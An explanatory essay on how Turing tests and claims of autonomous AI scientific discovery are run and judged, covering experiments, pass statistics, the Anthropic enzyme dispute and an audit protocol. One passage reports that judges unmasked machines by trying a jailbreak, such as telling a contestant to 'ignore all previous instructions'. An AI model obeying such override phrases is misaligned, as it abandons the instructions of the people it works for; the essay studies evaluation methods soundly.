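Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the San Diego experiment in which judges preferred GPT-4.5 to real people. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), they recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human contestant. The judge chatted with a person and a machine in side-by-side windows for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Software delayed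 the machine's messages so they wouldn't arrive suspiciously fast. The median conversation had only eight messages, enough for about four questions to each contestant.

GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B each played with and without a persona prompt that told them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. Jones and Bergen picked this prompt after trying five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study. The table shows how often judges chose each machine over the real person in the 1,023 games.

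| Machine | Persona prompt | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

If judges can't tell the difference, they should choose the machine about half the time. ELIZA's low score suggests that they weren't just guessing.

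Even without the persona, the models were told that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that they were human. They were also given recent news and the rules of the game, but not told how to act. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may not be as good at working out what that would take. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is a good defence of the claim that GPT-4.5 passed. But working out a plan from a stated goal seems closer to general capability than following somebody else's plan, so the 36% without the persona may be more informative than the 73% with it.

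The judges' questions also limit what a pass can show. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so a machine could win most games without showing whether it could do arithmetic. When explaining their verdicts, judges most often mentioned the contestant's writing style (27%) or how the conversation flowed (23%).

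Judges did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", for example by telling the contestant to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful, probably because models are trained on so much text about being in love or feeling the wind. One of the more reliable signs of a human was not knowing a fact that any AI should be able to give.

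Jones and Bergen then repeated the experiment with 205 online workers and 15-minute games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Over 396 games, judges chose GPT-5 over the human 59% of the time, LLaMA 56% and ELIZA 17%. The median conversation grew to 22 messages, or about 11 questions. This is still a fairly gentle test, because a machine that is hopeless at 5% of subjects would have a 57% chance of facing 11 random questions without being asked about any of them.

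GPT-5 scored lower than GPT-4.5, but this could be due to the change of model rather than the extra time. The comparison is cleaner for LLaMA, which was tested with online workers and used the same persona both times. Its score fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Differences this large would each occur by chance about one time in ten, and the judges were different people. The extra ten minutes may have helped the judges a little, but they still did no better than chance against LLaMA.

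### A game with no time limit

Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They ran 37 games in which GPT-4-Turbo posed as a human, and 37 in which a man posed as a woman. The judge sat in a separate room with one laptop for each contestant, had practised with the chat software, and had no time limit. Each participant played only once. The researchers excluded people from computer science and philosophy from the computer games, in line with Turing's rule against expert jurors.

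Judges identified GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games, but correctly identified the man and the woman in only 16 of 37. One sentence in the paper's results swaps these two scores, but the abstract and discussion make clear which is correct. To pass by Turing's own comparison, the machine needed to mislead judges about as often as the men did, but it misled them in one game and the men in 21.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that machines may have passed in other experiments because the time limits were short. Their own judges took about 14 minutes on average to identify the computer and 24 to identify the man and the woman. But judges were correct in all four games that ended within five minutes, and the length of a game had no significant effect on accuracy. These results don't show that time is unimportant, because judges made only one mistake in the computer games, so accuracy hardly varied,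 and a judge who spotted the machine early could stop early.

A better reason to doubt the time explanation is that judges in San Diego who had fifteen minutes, slightly longer than the average Canterbury judge took, picked the human over GPT-5 only 41% of the time. The Canterbury judges picked the human over GPT-4-Turbo 97% of the time, so something other than time must account for most of the difference.

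### Why the results differ

The model's age is one possible cause. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, and other old models have also failed in short games. Temtsin and colleagues describe an earlier three-player test in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine out of ten games, each seven minutes long. In San Diego, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA. But GPT-4o had no persona prompt there, and an old model may do much better with good instructions. Jones and Bergen cite an easier test, with one contestant at a time, in which GPT-4 had a persona prompt and judges took it for a human 54% of the time.

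Canterbury's instructions seem worse. GPT-4-Turbo had to use formal language, write no more than two sentences at a time and often make grammatical mistakes, which is an odd way for a student to chat. It also had to pause before answering, which a language model can't do by itself, so its replies may have arrived too quickly unless the software delayed them. Removing the persona prompt halved GPT-4.5's score in San Diego, so a poor prompt could plausibly lower a model's score a lot.

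The setting probably made a difference too. The model claimed to be a student at the University of Canterbury, and many of the judges were students there, so they could ask about lectures or the best place to buy lunch. San Diego students, who shared a campus with the human contestants, also judged better than online workers. LLaMA fooled 45% of the students and 65% of the workers. The Canterbury judges also had a quiet room and only one game to judge, while an online worker might have been distracted and judging a fourth game that afternoon.

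The model and its prompt look like the most important causes, but nobody has varied one factor at a time. An experimenter could do this with two models, two prompts and two time limits. Testing all eight combinations at 155 games each would take 1,240 games, fewer than the 1,419 that Jones and Bergen have already run. Repeating a few combinations in a supervised room would then show how much the setting contributes.

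### What happens as conversations get longer

Other studies give little evidence that time alone exposes a machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish in which judges recorded their opinions repeatedly during 36 games. Across 178 assessments, they were right 37% of the time, wrong 39% and undecided 24%. In their final verdicts, they were right 47% of the time, wrong 44% and undecided 8%, so they had become more willing to choose but hardly better at choosing correctly.

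*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports that players of the online game *Human or Not?*, who had only two minutes, identified bots 60% of the time. That is better than the fifteen-minute judges did against GPT-5. The comparison shows that you can infer little about a test's difficulty from its length unless you also know which machine took it. It doesn't show that two minutes is better than fifteen, because the game's bots were older.

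Reading more text doesn't reliably help people spot a machine either, though reading is different from asking questions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell human online discussions from generated ones. The length of a discussion had no significant overall effect on their accuracy. They did better with eight posts than with one, but were close to chance with 16, perhaps because they lost concentration.

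A conversation can also get worse as it gets longer without becoming much easier to identify as machine-made. *DialogueForge* (2025) used software to assess simulated conversations between people and chatbots. When the conversations grew from 6 to 12 turns, every model passed fewer quality checks, and the pass rate for Llama-3.3-70B fell by 44%. A separate measure of whether the conversations could be distinguished from human ones changed much less. *X-TURING* (2024), however, found that giving models more past dialogue to imitate generally raised their Turing test pass rates, up to a point.

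### Models that judge other models

If the judge's skill matters more than the length of the questioning, experimenters need a way to vary that skill. Language models are convenient judges because they can play thousands of games and some are much better at judging than others. In the Generalized Turing Test of Mitropolsky and colleagues, the judge is a copy of the system being imitated. For example, Claude might question a hidden contestant that is equally likely to be another copy of Claude or to be Gemini imitating Claude.

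For an imitator A and a target B, A passes if

$$P(\text{B judges correctly}) \leq \frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is how far above chance the testers will let the judge's accuracy go. If Claude recognises real copies of itself 80% of the time and catches Gemini 40% of the time, its overall accuracy is 60%. Gemini then passes if ε is 0.1 but fails if ε is 0.05. The formula doesn't say which value is right, but it does make testers say what they mean by "cannot distinguish".

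Mitropolsky and colleagues tried this with nine models and 2,160 games. The table shows how often each model fooled the others when it imitated them, how often it was right as a judge, and the average of the two. The last column ranks the models by their scores on an index that the company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks.

| Model | Fooled the judge | Correct as judge | Average | Benchmark rank |
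|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 81.0% | 76.9% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 77.2% | 74.7% | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.7% | 55.0% | 72.9% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.5% | 68.0% | 70.8% | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.5% | 56.8% | 65.6% | 6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 56.5% | 57.8% | 57.1% | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 49.5% | 44.8% | 47.1% | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 39.5% | 51.3% | 45.4% | 8 |
| Ministral 8B | 38.0% | 51.0% | 44.5% | 9 |

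Ranking the models by their averages gives nearly the same order as the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.97, even though the game has no fixed questions. However, the models range from very small to very large, so many reasonable tests would rank them in roughly this order. Fooling a judge and judging well are also quite different skills. GPT-5.4 was by far the best imitator but judged only slightly better than chance.

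Single pairings are harder to interpret than averages because one model may pass as a second, and the second as a third, even though the first can't pass as the third. At the strictest threshold, where ε is zero, the first model in such a chain could also pass as the third less than 60% of the time.

Longer questioning helps a judge who knows how to use it. When Gemini imitated Claude Opus, Claude judged correctly 40% of the time after one turn and 90% after three or more. When Gemini judged Claude's imitation, its accuracy rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% with more turns. Gemini still fooled the much weaker Ministral almost every time, however many turns Ministral had. The trial was small, with five pairs of models, but its results fit the human experiments well.

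Strong judges also asked harder questions than people do. Of the games that Mitropolsky and colleagues could classify, 62.6% included at least one question about a subject such as mathematics, logic, science or coding, and 88.5% included an attempt to recognise the model's style, identity or habits. The judges weren't relying entirely on style, because most results stayed about the same when the researchers told the leading models to ignore such clues, though some changed when Claude Opus was the judge.

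The method gives researchers a cheap way to compare judges before they pay for human experts, but it doesn't show that a machine can pass as a person. A model could be excellent at sounding like Claude because it has read a lot of Claude's writing.

### Clues that people miss

Judges can fail to spot a machine because its writing is indistinguishable from a person's, or because they overlook the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tried to separate these explanations. People and models answered questions about short stories involving lies, irony or misunderstandings. More than 3,800 human judges then saw a human answer and a machine answer to the same question and had to say which was which.

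Zhao and colleagues also trained simple statistical models on features such as length, typing errors and punctuation. These models separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5%, so the answers still contained clues, but human judges used them poorly. The researchers measured the judges' performance with d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as judges get better at telling two things apart. When asked to find the human answer, people scored 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 as a judge on the same task. Depending on the exact formula, a d′ of 0.27 means an unbiased judge is right about 55–58% of the time, and 2.01 means about 84–92%.

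So people's difficulty in identifying GPT-5 reflects their skill at detection as much as GPT-5's ability. But the clues that identified the machine are weak evidence about its ability. GPT-5 used denser punctuation and made fewer typing errors than people did, as a careful editor would, and neither difference suggests limited intelligence.

*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges on 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego experiment. The original human judges had identified the right contestant in 55% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%, GPT-5.5 in 76%, and GPTZero, a commercial program that looks for statistical signs of machine writing, in 89%.

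Persona prompts fooled the language models acting as judges nearly as effectively as they fooled people. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% against machines without a persona to 59% against those with one, while human judges' accuracy fell from 69% to 40%. Personas barely changed GPTZero's accuracy, but it was only 59% accurate against ELIZA, whose canned replies don't statistically resemble a language model's. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified ELIZA every time.

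The best of these automated judges came out after the models they were judging, so they may have had the advantage of seeing those models' writing during training. But they had a big handicap, because they could only read what other people had asked. Hager and colleagues found no simple relationship between conversation length and accuracy, which isn't surprising when the judge can't use the extra turns to follow up a suspicious answer.

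Machine judges sometimes do worse than people. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested nine models as judges of spoken conversations. The models were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 73% for people, and several labeled almost everything human.

There is little evidence on whether human expertise helps. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots reliably predicted who would judge well. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent users were better at identifying GPT-5's answers, but not at identifying the human ones. Both studies relied on self-reported experience. Using a chatbot every day to write emails doesn't make someone an expert in how it fails, so we can't infer from these results how well a researcher whose job is to find models' weaknesses would do.

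Judges can also be experts on the human contestant. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system that imitated one of the researchers using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues of the researcher had up to ten minutes to identify the real person. They chose the person over the machine in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, where the machine competed against a friend who was also imitating the researcher, they chose the machine seven times. The rules banned questions such as what someone gave you for your birthday, which removed much of the advantage of knowing the person.

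### How many games make a pass

Both of Wellyanto and colleagues' results are compatible with guessing, because 10 or 20 rounds can't show much. The same problem affects any test with only a few judges. Suppose each judge has an 80% chance of unmasking a machine, independently of the others. The chance that it fools at least two out of three is

$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

A machine that judges usually catch will therefore pass about one trial in ten. If its developer can keep trying, the chance of at least one pass in ten trials is

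$$1 - (1 - 0.104)^{10} \approx 0.67$$

The Kurzweil–Kapor bet uses a two-out-of-three rule, although its ranking condition should make lucky passes rarer. Under that rule, even a perfect imitator would pass only half the time if each judge had to choose between it and one person. It is therefore less than five times as likely to pass as the machine that judges usually catch, so a single pass is fairly weak evidence.

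Large experiments can still have a bad pass rule. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if judges don't choose it as the human significantly less than half the time, so running fewer games makes it easier to pass. For example, when online workers judged GPT-4.5 without a persona, they correctly picked the human in 44 of 76 games, or 58%. That isn't significantly better than guessing, so the model passed with that group. Jones and Bergen recognise the difficulty and use ELIZA to check that their judges can spot a weak machine, but judges who can spot ELIZA may still miss smaller differences.

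It would be better to require evidence that judges are right less than some fixed percentage of the time, such as 60%. If they are really guessing, the number of independent games needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{(0.60 - 0.50)^2} \approx 155$$

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a maximum 5% risk of wrongly passing a machine that judges identify 60% of the time, and 0.842 corresponds to an 80% chance of passing an indistinguishable machine. Lowering the 60% limit to 55% would require about 620 games.

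The main San Diego results also pass this stricter rule. In the fifteen-minute games, judges were right 41% of the time against GPT-5, and the upper end of the plausible range is about 47% (a one-sided 95% limit that treats the games as independent). The upper limit for LLaMA is about 51%. But students judging LLaMA were right in 59 of 108 games, which gives an upper limit of about 62%. That result passes Jones and Bergen's rule but fails the stricter one. The Finnish test also met the standard its researchers had set in advance, but it had only 36 games, so the judges' true accuracy could easily have been 65%.

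Showing that a machine fails can take far fewer games. Judges who guessed would get at least 36 out of 37 right less than once in a billion experiments, so Canterbury's sample was large enough to show that its judges could identify GPT-4-Turbo.

Games with the same judge aren't fully independent, because some judges are better at spotting the machine. If each judge plays four games, and the results of any two have a correlation of 0.2, the number of games needed rises from 155 to 248. An average can also hide the skilled judges a difficult test is meant to find. If nine out of ten judges guess and the tenth is always right, the group is right only 55% of the time, and the machine could pass with enough games.

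Organisers can't identify expert judges by high scores alone, because if 200 people guess at random in ten games each, about two will get at least nine right. Organisers need to retest the high scorers against the same machine before calling them experts.

### What a difficult test should record

Organisers should record the exact version of the model, its full instructions, any tools it could use and the delays before its replies. They should also report every failed attempt and every prompt they tried first. Jones and Bergen published their anonymised transcripts, so Hager and colleagues could test new judges on conversations with a model that OpenAI had already withdrawn.

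To measure the effect of time, judges should give a verdict and a confidence rating at fixed points, perhaps after 5, 15, 30, 60 and 120 minutes, then continue the same game. This avoids comparing judges who stopped because they were sure with judges who kept going because they weren't. Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing at least 44 minutes per game if the experiment includes men imitating women, which would have been enough for about 97% of their own games. Some judges should be experts whose job is to find weaknesses in AI systems. Jones and Bergen suggest paying judges for correct answers and letting them practise with feedback, which would show whether ordinary judges can learn to do as well as the experts.

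The most important thing to record is what gave the machine away. A judge who identifies it by its overly neat punctuation has learned almost nothing about its general capability, whereas one who identifies it because it can't follow a rule she changed ten minutes earlier has found a real weakness. Someone who doesn't know which contestant is which should therefore mark the answers for correctness, and the organisers should publish those marks alongside the verdicts. Readers could then distinguish a machine that was easy to identify but got everything right from one that convinced the judge it was human but couldn't do the work.

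## Can it be shown that the machine did the research itself?

The organisers of a Turing test can cut a machine off from the outside world for two hours and be fairly sure that nobody is helping it. But a research project may last for months, and people usually build the tools, supply the data and watch the progress. The finished paper looks the same no matter who had the decisive idea. A discovery is therefore good evidence of a machine's capability only if somebody can separate the machine's work from everyone else's.

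People who agree about what a machine did can still disagree about whether it worked alone. Kitano doesn't count the robot scientist Adam as autonomous, but King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. King, who helped build Adam, is referring to its cycle of forming hypotheses, choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Asking who did each part of the work is more useful than arguing over the word "autonomous".

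### Where human work can hide

Suppose a company announces that its AI has worked out why a bakery's sourdough keeps collapsing. People could have done much of the work in at least five ways.

The owner may have asked the AI why the bread collapses on Mondays. Noticing that it happens only on Mondays was probably half the work of solving the problem, and the owner had already done that. Engineers may also have written a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and repeated attempts) that makes the AI compare flour, temperature and resting time for every batch. The comparison would then look like the AI's idea, although the engineers built it in.

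An employee may also have typed "have you checked the fridge?" halfway through. Or the AI may have had access to the baker's private notebook, which records that the dough starter sits in the cold all weekend, either because the notebook was among the project files or because the AI learned its contents in training. Finally, the company may have run the AI 40 times, got 39 wrong answers, and had a person who knew good bread from bad pick out the one it announced.

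Human scientists routinely get this kind of help. Doctoral students get questions from supervisors, equipment from engineers and suggestions from colleagues, and they still earn their doctorates. It would be unfair to give a machine no credit because it had help. Its work should be compared with that of a person who had the same help, which requires a record of the help the machine received.

### The enzyme system that Anthropic credited to Claude

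On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did this "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and a long row of repeated DNA sequences. The row resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

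*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude agents searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents identified more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, selected about 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20, according to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*. One agent noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA. It counted them, measured their spacing and searched the scientific literature before reporting to the researchers. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) reports a total of 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, without human intervention.

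According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic says its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* says humans also did the final interpretation, and concludes that this was not a fully autonomous laboratory discovery. That seems right. In King's classification, the agents were an "agentic scientific system", which can plan and carry out research on a computer but doesn't need to act in the physical world.

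Yoon and colleagues also made a real contribution by choosing the question. Their test case was reverse transcriptases, and biologists already knew that in bacteria these enzymes often come with a partner protein and RNAs encoded nearby. Anyone who asks for unusual examples of such an enzyme is already looking in a promising place. But the instruction didn't tell the agents which of 200,000 enzymes to look beside.

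The harness may have mattered more. In a separate experiment that Infobae describes, Anthropic gave seven of its models the relevant sequences and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats at least 90% of the time. When the same DNA was in files, alongside a set of analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%. In 39% of those attempts, it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. An engineer can therefore nearly triple how often a model notices the repeats by changing how it sees the data, without telling it anything about biology.

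This experiment also shows how small a decisive hint could be. A capable model can easily spot the repeats once it has the right stretch of DNA. Most of the difficulty is in getting to that stretch, and a person could remove that difficulty by pasting in one sequence.

### Ten failed repeats and a group in Copenhagen

Anthropic ran the search ten more times with the same system and instructions, and none of the runs found the repeats. Publishing this was to its credit. It means that the discovery depended partly on luck, though ten runs can't say exactly how much. If each run had a 26% chance of success, ten failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, because

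$$(1 - 0.26)^{10} \approx 0.05$$

One success followed by ten failures is poor evidence of the reliability that robust AGI requires. The true success rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about one in four.

The repeats are also relevant to a more serious dispute. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, quotes an expert at the University of Copenhagen whose team had been sharing its research with Claude. He said the new finding matched the team's work. The team says it had studied the system for four years.

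If that is correct, unpublished human work might have reached the agents in several ways. Anthropic might have trained a later model on the conversations, the agents might have looked them up, or an employee might have known about the work and phrased the instructions accordingly. None of these would require dishonesty. Anthropic says that a single team handles everything from training Claude in biology to running the laboratory, so knowledge could pass between the two without anybody intending it.

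But two groups can also find the same thing independently, especially when part of it has already been published. A 2021 paper on a virus called MarsHill had described the enzyme and proposed an RNA associated with it. A 2023 paper on a related virus noted that all the giant staphylococcus viruses analysed carry a reverse transcriptase. Anthropic claims only the recognition of the repeats and the partner gene as new, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. The same week as the announcement, a team that included Stanford researchers reported similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes, which it had found with a model trained only on DNA.

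The ten failures are evidence against a strong leak. If the instructions had pointed towards the repeats, or if the model had clearly remembered them, some of the repeat runs should have found them. The failures are much weaker evidence against a slight leak. If a faint memory from training raised the chance of success to 5% per run, all ten runs would still fail about 60% of the time.

Yoon and colleagues also have session transcripts that show the agent recognising the repeats directly in the DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This is a good reason to think the agent saw the pattern instead of reciting it. It doesn't explain why the agent was looking at that stretch of DNA, and a faint memory would have helped it choose where to look.

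On balance, the public evidence favours Anthropic's account of how the agent noticed the repeats, but it does not settle whether the Copenhagen group's work made the agent more likely to look there. Anthropic last modified its announcement on 28 October 2026, a month after the dispute became public. The announcement still includes the headline and the claim of "only high-level direction".

### An audit in three gates

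In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose the Discovery Certification Protocol to replace some of this guesswork with measurement. Before the run, the team registers the task, the model, the tools, the budget, the starting information and the rule for choosing the final output. Auditors then put the result through three checks, or gates. The result has to be something they can score, such as a program's speed or a recipe's yield.

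Gate 1 asks whether the result is a useful improvement. The auditors score it on data that the agent never saw, and compare it with a baseline that the team registered in advance. The requirement is

$$\text{LCB}\,[\mu(A^*) - \mu(b)] \geq \delta_{\min}$$

where μ is the average score, A* is the agent's final output, b is the baseline, and δ<sub>min</sub> is the smallest gain worth having. LCB means the lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate of the gain that allows for luck in the choice of test cases.

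Gate 2 tests whether the agent needed to do the research. If an agent runs 87 experiments and produces a fast program, the underlying model might have been able to write an equally fast one from general knowledge, without the experiments. To find out, the auditors start fresh agents with the same model, tools, budget and starting information, along with every web page the original agent read. They withhold the history of the original run and any new measurements. A fresh agent may use any valid method, and it recovers the result if it comes within a small tolerance of the original score. A single recovery refutes the claim that the research was needed.

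If nobody recovers the result, the auditors calculate how high the true recovery rate could still be. Let p be the chance that one fresh agent succeeds. The chance that 96 independent agents all fail is (1 − p)<sup>96</sup>. Ning and colleagues accept a 1% risk of error, so they find the value of p at which this would happen 1% of the time:

$$(1 - p)^{96} = 0.01 \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.01^{1/96} \approx 0.047$$

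The auditors can then be 99% confident that a fresh agent's chance is at most 4.7%. These audits set the limit at 5%, and confirming with that confidence that the chance is within the limit requires at least 90 attempts.

An agent with a 4.7% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in 20 attempts about 62% of the time, so a company that quietly ran 20 agents and published the best result could easily present a lucky guess as research. Ning and colleagues deal with this by counting the whole procedure as one attempt. If the company picked the best of 20, each challenger also gets 20 candidates and the same rule for choosing among them.

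Gate 3, which is optional, tests whether the agent learned from its experiments. The auditors copy the agent at a point they chose in advance and run the copies in pairs. One copy gets truthful results from the experiments it chooses, while the other gets a neutral message with no useful measurements. If the copies with real results do much better, the feedback was helping. The auditors also check that the wording of the neutral message doesn't itself harm the agent's performance, by comparing two kinds of uninformative message on problems whose answers are already in the starting information.

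### Results of the first audits

Ning and colleagues tried the protocol on several tasks, with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In one, the agent chose database indexes to reduce the work of answering queries. In another, it looked for the best of 32,768 recipes for a simulated catalyst. Two others used real datasets, one on yacht hydrodynamics and one on radar returns from the ionosphere. The last column of the table gives the number of copies that reached the required score with truthful feedback and the number that reached it with neutral feedback.

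| Task | Agent's score | Score needed to match it | Best fresh agent | Fresh agents that matched | Truthful / neutral feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database indexes | 0.886 | 0.881 | 0.673 | 0 of 96 | 30 of 30 / 0 of 30 |
| Simulated catalyst | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.815 | 0 of 96 | 30 of 30 / 0 of 30 |
| Device calibration | 1.000 | 0.950 | 0.713 | 0 of 80 | Not run |
| Yacht data | 0.768 | 0.718 | 0.464 | 0 of 96 | 9 of 30 / 0 of 30 |
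| Ionosphere data | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.417 | 0 of 96 | 16 of 30 / 0 of 30 |
| Packing problem | 0.935 | 0.933 | 0.936 | Yes, on one attempt | Not run |

The packing problem shows why Gate 2 is useful. The agent improved on the baseline, but a fresh agent without the feedback the first had received did slightly better. Anyone who saw only the original score would have credited the research process with an improvement the model could make without it.

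The yacht task is closer to real research, though still small. Four on-or-off choices, such as whether to take logarithms of the predicted quantity, give 16 versions of a prediction program. The agent starts with the performance of two versions, measures eight more, and predicts the other six. Its score depends on how well the completed table of results shows the effect of each choice. For example, the agent estimated that taking logarithms improved performance by 0.133, when the true figure was 0.128.

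Part of the agent's advantage came from having the measurements, because the evaluator copies them straight into the table. Ning and colleagues found that the eight measurements alone, with an average in place of the other six, would have scored 0.299. The agent's predictions raised the score to 0.768, so it had worked out something about the versions it never measured.

Both real-data tasks passed Gates 1 and 2, but Gate 3 was inconclusive on both. To pass it, the copies with truthful feedback had to beat the others by at least 30 percentage points even at the bottom of a 99% range. The range was −8 to 57 points for the yacht data, and an altered file also left one of the checks incomplete. The range was 9 to 78 points for the ionosphere data, and the comparison of uninformative messages was also too imprecise. More copies might settle the ionosphere result, where the observed difference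 was 53 points. They probably wouldn't be enough for the yacht task to pass, because its observed difference was exactly 30 points, the minimum required for the bottom of the range.

The audits were also trial runs. Ning and colleagues both collected and checked the records, whereas a formal certificate requires an independent authority to review and countersign the evidence. None of the audits received a formal certificate.

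Zero recoveries can also mean that the fresh agents were bad at the task for some irrelevant reason. The protocol includes control runs to guard against this, and all 45 succeeded in each of the real-data audits. But the agents in those runs only had to copy a marker from a file and submit it, so their success shows that the software worked, not that the agents made a serious attempt. The database and catalyst audits used somewhat harder controls. In the catalyst audit, the agent received a full set of informative results for a new reaction and had to submit the best recipe.

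### What the audit can and can't catch

Gate 2 is good at exposing knowledge that was available from the start. If a model memorised the answer in training, fresh copies would probably remember it too. If the baker's notebook was in the project files, the challengers also receive it.

Hints given during a run have the opposite effect. Suppose a supervisor in the yacht study had typed "taking logarithms helps a lot" halfway through. The fresh agents wouldn't receive this message, so they would be less likely to match the score, and the result would look more like a discovery. Under Ning and colleagues' rule, guidance that people fix in advance goes into the starting information, while guidance that they choose after seeing results makes the project a joint human and machine effort. The rule depends on a complete log, and they assume that the people making the claim might cheat, so they want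 an independent body to hold the records and the sealed test.

The audit doesn't measure the value of the question or the harness, because the challengers get the same ones as the agent. The agent could therefore pass all three gates without being able to choose a question of its own.

The enzyme search would be awkward to audit in this way because all its data were in the database from the beginning, so there were no new measurements to withhold. The ten reruns had everything the first run had, so their failure measures how repeatable the process was, like the 9 out of 30 for the yacht data. Auditors would also have to turn "noticed something interesting" into a score, perhaps by crediting only reports that describe both the repeats and the partner gene.

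### Taking the guidance away

Another way to measure human help is to remove it gradually. *ASI-Bench* (2026) measures how far agents' scores fall as they get less guidance on 60 research projects from 11 disciplines.

The drop in an agent's score when guidance is removed is more informative than either score alone. For example, two agents might both score 70 when given the question, the method and a list of steps, but with only the question, one might score 65 and the other 25. They follow a plan equally well, but the second depended on a person for most of the planning, which the guided scores alone wouldn't show.

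People would lose points too, so human contestants need to do the same projects with the same instructions. If a chemist scores 80 with a full protocol and 50 without one, her 30-point drop doesn't show that she can't do research. A 45-point drop in a machine's score would still be a bad sign compared with hers, but a weaker one than if people lost no points.

Scoring also gets harder as the agent gets less guidance. An agent with a detailed plan will usually try to do what the markers expect, but one with only a broad question might choose a different but sensible approach, which a marking scheme based on the original project could penalise. Some of the fall in scores would then come from the marking. Even the version with the least guidance starts from a project that people thought worth doing, so this kind of test can measure planning much better than the choice of a problem.

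### How laboratories measure their own systems

AI companies measure autonomy for a different reason, which is to learn how much of their own research their systems can do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and it says "people still set our research priorities".

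More than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, because interns need help too, but it means that a success rate can include tasks the system didn't finish by itself. If a hypothetical agent completed 80 of 100 tasks and people intervened in 44 of those 80, it finished only 36% of the tasks by itself, less than half its 80% success rate.

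The number of interventions is a rough measure. Clicking "approve" and rewriting a broken experiment may each count as one intervention. A person may also step in out of impatience, when the agent would have found the mistake ten minutes later. It would be more useful to know how many tasks fail if nobody steps in, which can only be learned by running some tasks without intervention.

Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which Business Today reports as 26%. In its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic dates that figure to August and puts the February share at under 1%. Claude does this work under human supervision, and Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings.

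A modest error by the rater could matter a lot. Suppose it recognises all the work that Claude really leads, but also gives Claude credit for 10% of the work that people lead. If the true share is s, the reported share will be

$$s + 0.1(1 - s) = 0.26$$

so s is about 18%. The February figure offers some reassurance. A rater that made this mistake 10% of the time would have reported at least 10% in February, not less than 1%. If Anthropic used the same rater and the same rules in both months, most of the rise is probably real. The rater might still have become less accurate as people and Claude shared more of the work, because there would be many more borderline cases to judge.

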